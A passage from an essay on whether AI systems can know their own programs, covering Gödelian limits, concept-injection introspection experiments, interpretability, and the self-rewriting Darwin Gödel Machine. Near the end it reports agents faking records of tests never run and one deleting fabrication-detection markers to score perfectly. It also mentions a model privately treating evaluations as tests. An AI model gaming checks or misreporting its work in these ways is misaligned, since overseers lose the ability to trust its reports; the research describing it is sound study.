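Only the first limit is purely Gödelian, and it would also apply to a human mathematician who accepted only proofs in T. The second affects any system that trusts only proofs and has to justify its trust in the theory it uses. A system that accepts strong evidence can avoid this second limit, even though it can't prove its theory consistent either. AI developers test a new language model and compare the results before replacing an old one, rather than requiring a mathematical proof, so the Löbian obstacle doesn't arise. But good behaviour in tests may be weak evidence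 about what a model will do elsewhere, and the incompleteness theorems have no bearing on that problem.

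## What current AI systems can tell about their own workings

Today's language models can tell very little about their own programs, mainly because these programs are enormous and nobody wrote them to be read.

A language model receives text and calculates a probability for each possible next token, which is a word or part of a word. It turns each token in the text into a list of numbers, then uses its weights to transform these lists through dozens of layers. Researchers call the intermediate lists activations. The model uses its weights at every step, but it normally receives only text as input, so it cannot read them, just as people cannot read the strengths of the connections between their neurons.

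Gemma 3 27B, an open model from Google, has about 27 billion weights, which would fill roughly a quarter of a million novels if written out with five digits each. An AI agent that can run code could test whether such a file is its own program without reading it all. It can run the file as a second model, switch off the randomness in both, and compare their answers to a thousand prompts. If the answers match, the file is very probably the program it is running. The evidence isn't perfect, because a file altered to misbehave only after one rare phrase would pass the same test. But the agent would have a transparent name for itself, in Benacerraf's sense, and good reason to think it was the right one. A person would need a brain scan to do the same, and a theory of the brain that nobody has yet.

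The file containing a model's weights doesn't show what they compute. *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026) quotes Elhage and colleagues, who compare working this out to recovering readable source code from a compiled program. The comparison understates the difficulty, because weights, unlike most compiled programs, never had source code to recover.

For a model alone, this difficulty comes from the number of possible prompts, not from any incompleteness theorem. A model that accepts prompts up to a fixed length has only finitely many possible prompts, so a finite search would show whether any of them makes a particular word the most probable continuation. But with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 10^500 prompts of just 100 tokens, far too many to try. An agent that can write unlimited notes to itself isn't finite in this way, and questions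 about what it will eventually do can be as hard as determining whether an arbitrary program stops.

### Noticing an inserted concept

Researchers have therefore asked a more modest question, whether a model can report anything true about its own activations. Asking the model directly doesn't help much, because its training text is full of people describing their thoughts, and it can imitate them. According to Quanta Magazine's *New Research Tests Whether AI Models Know Their Own Thoughts* (2026), Jack Lindsey of Anthropic began working around this problem in 2025 by inserting concepts into models' activations and asking the models whether they noticed.

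In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Lindsey (2026) obtained a pattern of activity for each of 50 words by asking the model to talk about the word, recording its activations just before it replied, and subtracting the average for other words. He then told the model that a researcher might inject "thoughts" into its mind and asked whether it detected one. In some trials he added one of the patterns to the model's activations, and in others he added nothing. To succeed, the model had to say it detected something before writing the word, and then name the concept correctly. The order matters because a model that has already written "bread" for no apparent reason could work out from its own text that something was wrong.

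Claude Opus 4.1 succeeded in about 20% of trials with the best layer and strength of injection. In 100 trials without an injection, it never claimed to detect one. Lindsey also injected the patterns while the model answered unrelated questions to which the right answer was no, and found that they didn't make it more inclined to say yes.

Most trials still failed, some in strange ways. After an injection of "ocean", the model replied, "I don't detect an injected thought. The ocean remains calm and undisturbed." When the model detected an injected thought, it often added details about how the thought felt. Lindsey couldn't verify these details and suspected the model had invented them.

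In another experiment, he wrote the start of the model's reply himself and included an out-of-place word. When asked about the word afterwards, the model typically called it an accident. But if he had also injected the matching concept into the model's earlier activations, it accepted the word as intended. The model's account of what it meant to say therefore depends partly on its earlier activations, and altering them can give it a false memory of an intention.

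Even a model that scored perfectly on the first test would be far from knowing which program it is running. It would be reporting a temporary state, as a person reports a headache, and many different programs could produce the same report.

### Knowing oneself better than others do

A model's predictions about itself might come from general knowledge about language models. To rule this out, researchers look for privileged access, the model's ability to report something about itself that an outsider with the same public information can't. An early test, *Looking Inward* (Binder, Chua and colleagues, 2024), compared a model's predictions of its own behaviour with those of a second model trained on examples of that behaviour. The first model's predictions were more accurate, but only on fairly simple tasks and after special training. It did poorly when the behaviour involved long outputs such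 as stories.

Song, Hu and Mahowald (2025), in *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language*, tested whether 21 open models have privileged access to what they have learned about grammar. The probabilities a model assigns to sentences measure this knowledge directly, and the model can also be asked whether a sentence is grammatical. If it had privileged access, its answers should match its own probabilities better than they match those of a nearly identical model. Song and colleagues found no such advantage.

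This doesn't contradict Lindsey's result, since a system might notice a disturbance in its activations and still have no special insight into its grammar. The negative finding also doesn't hold for every kind of self-knowledge. *Me, Myself, and π* (2026) introduced a benchmark on which leading models showed privileged access to their own policies, meaning what they would do in various situations. Success on one kind of task didn't automatically carry over to others.

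A model can also have privileged access to its answers without learning how it produces them. To predict its answer to a question, it can work out the answer and report that. This would give it an advantage over outsiders, but it would be running its program without describing it. Similarly, someone who tests whether they can still recite a poem by reciting it learns nothing about how memory works.

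### What the injection test measures

Macar and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, repeated the injection test with 500 concepts on open models, whose weights anyone can inspect. The table gives their results for three versions of Gemma 3 27B. The base version was trained only to continue text, while the released version was also trained to act as an assistant. In the third, they removed the pattern of activity that leads the released model to refuse requests.

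| Version | Reports an injection when there is one | Reports one when there is none |
|---|---|---|
| Base | About 40% | 42.3% |
| Released | 10.8% | 0% |
| Released, with refusal removed | 63.8% | 7.3% |

The base version did no better than chance. The released version could distinguish the two cases but usually answered no, and removing refusal showed that it could detect many more injections than it reported. Macar and colleagues suspect that assistant training teaches models to deny having thoughts. They traced detection to groups of features in the network. Some respond to disturbances soon after the injection and suppress later features that otherwise produce the answer "No".

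A prompt can have a similar effect. Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (2026), in *Latent Introspection*, gave a 32-billion-weight Qwen model a document arguing that AI introspection is possible. The model's sensitivity to injections rose from 0.3% to 39.9%, while false positives increased by only 0.6%. Even without the document, the signal was present inside the model, but it faded in the last layers before the answer.

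These results show that something in the models detects the injection, but it may detect little more than an irregularity. Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, found that large open models can often detect that something happened without identifying what, and tend to guess common concrete words such as "apple". Pearson-Vogel and colleagues did find some information about content. Their model's answers gave 1.05 bits of information about which of nine concepts was injected, compared with about 3.17 bits for perfect identification.

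Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, tested whether models can tell an injection from anything else odd. They added a third kind of trial, which left the activations unchanged but used a prompt saying that the model was obsessed with some concept. Llama 3.1 70B did well when it only had to distinguish injections from normal trials. But it often called the odd prompts injections too, and when it could choose between "injection", "manipulated prompt" and "neither", it did little better than chance. Qwen 3 32B also failed to distinguish injections from manipulated prompts.

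Singh and colleagues point out that a very simple program could pass Lindsey's version of the test by measuring the overall size of the activations and printing "my activations were altered" whenever the size exceeded a threshold. The report would be true and would depend on the internal state in the right way, but nobody would credit the program with examining its own thoughts. They conclude that current tests haven't established introspection in models, not that models lack it.

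In *LLM Introspection*, published on 4 December, Shiller (2026) reran a year of injection experiments on many models and called the results "fairly messy". He found that other factors can account for much of what looks like introspection in open models. The most promising candidates belong to companies that don't let outsiders alter the models' activations, so he puts the burden on researchers with access to show that those models are different. It's also unclear what standard a model should have to meet, since philosophers and psychologists still disagree about how far human introspection is an illusion.

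### Reading a model from outside

Interpretability researchers try to find out what a network computes by examining its weights and activations. If they succeeded completely, a model could learn about its program by reading their findings, without needing to introspect.

Researchers have found it difficult to explain a model's mechanisms completely, and they are still far from doing so. In *Interpretability team priorities update* (3 December 2026), Lindsey writes that his team at Anthropic has moved away from its long-term aim of fully explaining networks, towards safety work that could produce benefits within about 18 months. Google DeepMind's interpretability team had announced a similar change a year earlier, in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*.

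Lindsey reports better progress with translating internal activity into text. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes one method, which trains two copies of the model under study. The first learns to describe an activation in words, and the second learns to reconstruct the activation from the description alone. Training rewards the pair for accurate reconstruction, so the description has to carry information about the activation. When Anthropic examined Claude Opus 4.6 before its release, such descriptions revealed cases in which the model treated the situation as a test with no mention of this in its output.

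The training rewards reconstruction, not truth, so a description could include invented details that help the second copy or don't hurt it. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore checked their findings with other methods. Anthropic already uses tools of this kind for monitoring, but Lindsey's team doesn't consider them reliable enough to be the main line of defence.

The method also comes fairly close to a machine studying itself, since both readers begin as copies of the model they read. Benacerraf's argument about an exact copy implies they would face the same limits on proof as the original. But they learn about the original's activations by training on evidence, which his argument doesn't restrict.

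Translating activations reveals what a model is processing at a given moment, but the model's own reports cover only part of that processing. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) describes a small collection of patterns in Claude, each linked to a word, that Claude can report when asked what it is thinking about. Claude is less able to report the rest of its processing. A model could also study the reasoning it writes down before answering, but this record may be getting less complete. Lindsey notes that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning.

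Some researchers are more hopeful about a full explanation. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (2026), Cammarata argues that most neurons, the basic units of a network, are understandable, even in models with trillions of weights. Researchers could make sense of almost none of the neurons in the last layer of an older image-recognition network. After ordinary improvements to the design, with the same size and training data, they could make sense of 99 to 100% of them. The broader claim is a working hypothesis, and outsiders can't yet check whether it holds for the leading companies' models. If it does, it would help self-knowledge a great deal, but someone would still have to work out from a list of what each neuron does how billions of weights behave together, including on prompts that nobody has tried.

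### Rewriting code without proofs

A system can also improve its program without fully understanding it. *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, May 2025) describes a coding agent that rewrites itself. Unlike Schmidhuber's Gödel machine, after which it is named, the agent doesn't have to prove that a change is an improvement before making it.

The agent consists of a language model and a much smaller program that gives the model tools and organizes its work. Only the smaller program changes. In each round, the system picks an agent from a growing archive. A language model reads records of that agent's failures and suggests a change, and the agent edits its own code to make it. The new version then takes a set of programming tests. If it can still edit code, it joins the archive, and the better it scores, the more likely the system is to pick it in a later round.

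After 80 rounds, the best agent's score on SWE-bench, a collection of real problems from open-source software projects, had risen from 20% to 50%. On Polyglot, a set of exercises in several programming languages, the score rose from 14.2% to 30.7%. The language model doing the tasks stayed the same within each experiment, so the gains came from the rewritten code. Some of the useful changes were ordinary, such as a better tool for editing files and making several attempts and choosing the best.

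The agent knows the code it rewrites, since it can read all of it, predict roughly what a change will do and check the prediction. It has no comparable knowledge of the language model's weights, which it does not change and which determine most of what it does.

Relying on tests can also go wrong. Some agents faked records of tests they had never run. When Zhang and colleagues asked the system to reduce such fabrications, one agent got a perfect score by deleting the markers the researchers used to detect them. Requiring a proof might not have prevented this, because if the designers had defined utility as that score, deleting the markers would have been a provable improvement.

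### Whether incompleteness is part of the cause

The injection experiments give a fairly direct reason to doubt that Gödel's theorems explain the current failures. Macar and colleagues trained a single list of numbers and added it to the model's activations. Detection rose by 75 percentage points on concepts that hadn't appeared in this training, without more false positives. Under a Gödelian limit, adding the missing statement as an axiom leaves the enlarged program with another statement it can't prove. Here, a small adjustment removed most of the failures, and no equivalent failures took their place.

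Interpretability researchers also have trouble explaining a model's weights, even though they aren't studying themselves. If self-reference caused the problem, one would expect an outsider with stronger axioms to do much better than the model itself. Human researchers have no such advantage, because stronger axioms don't help with 27 billion unlabelled numbers. Better tools have helped, and an AI agent with its own weights file could use the same ones.

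None of this counts against Benacerraf's argument, which is only about proof. A language model doesn't prove anything about its program by correctly reporting an injected concept, and its failures to report one aren't due to a limit on what it can prove. Complete success at interpretability wouldn't refute him either, because the theorem-checking system A still couldn't prove its own theory consistent, even with a correct explanation of every weight and every line of code it runs on.
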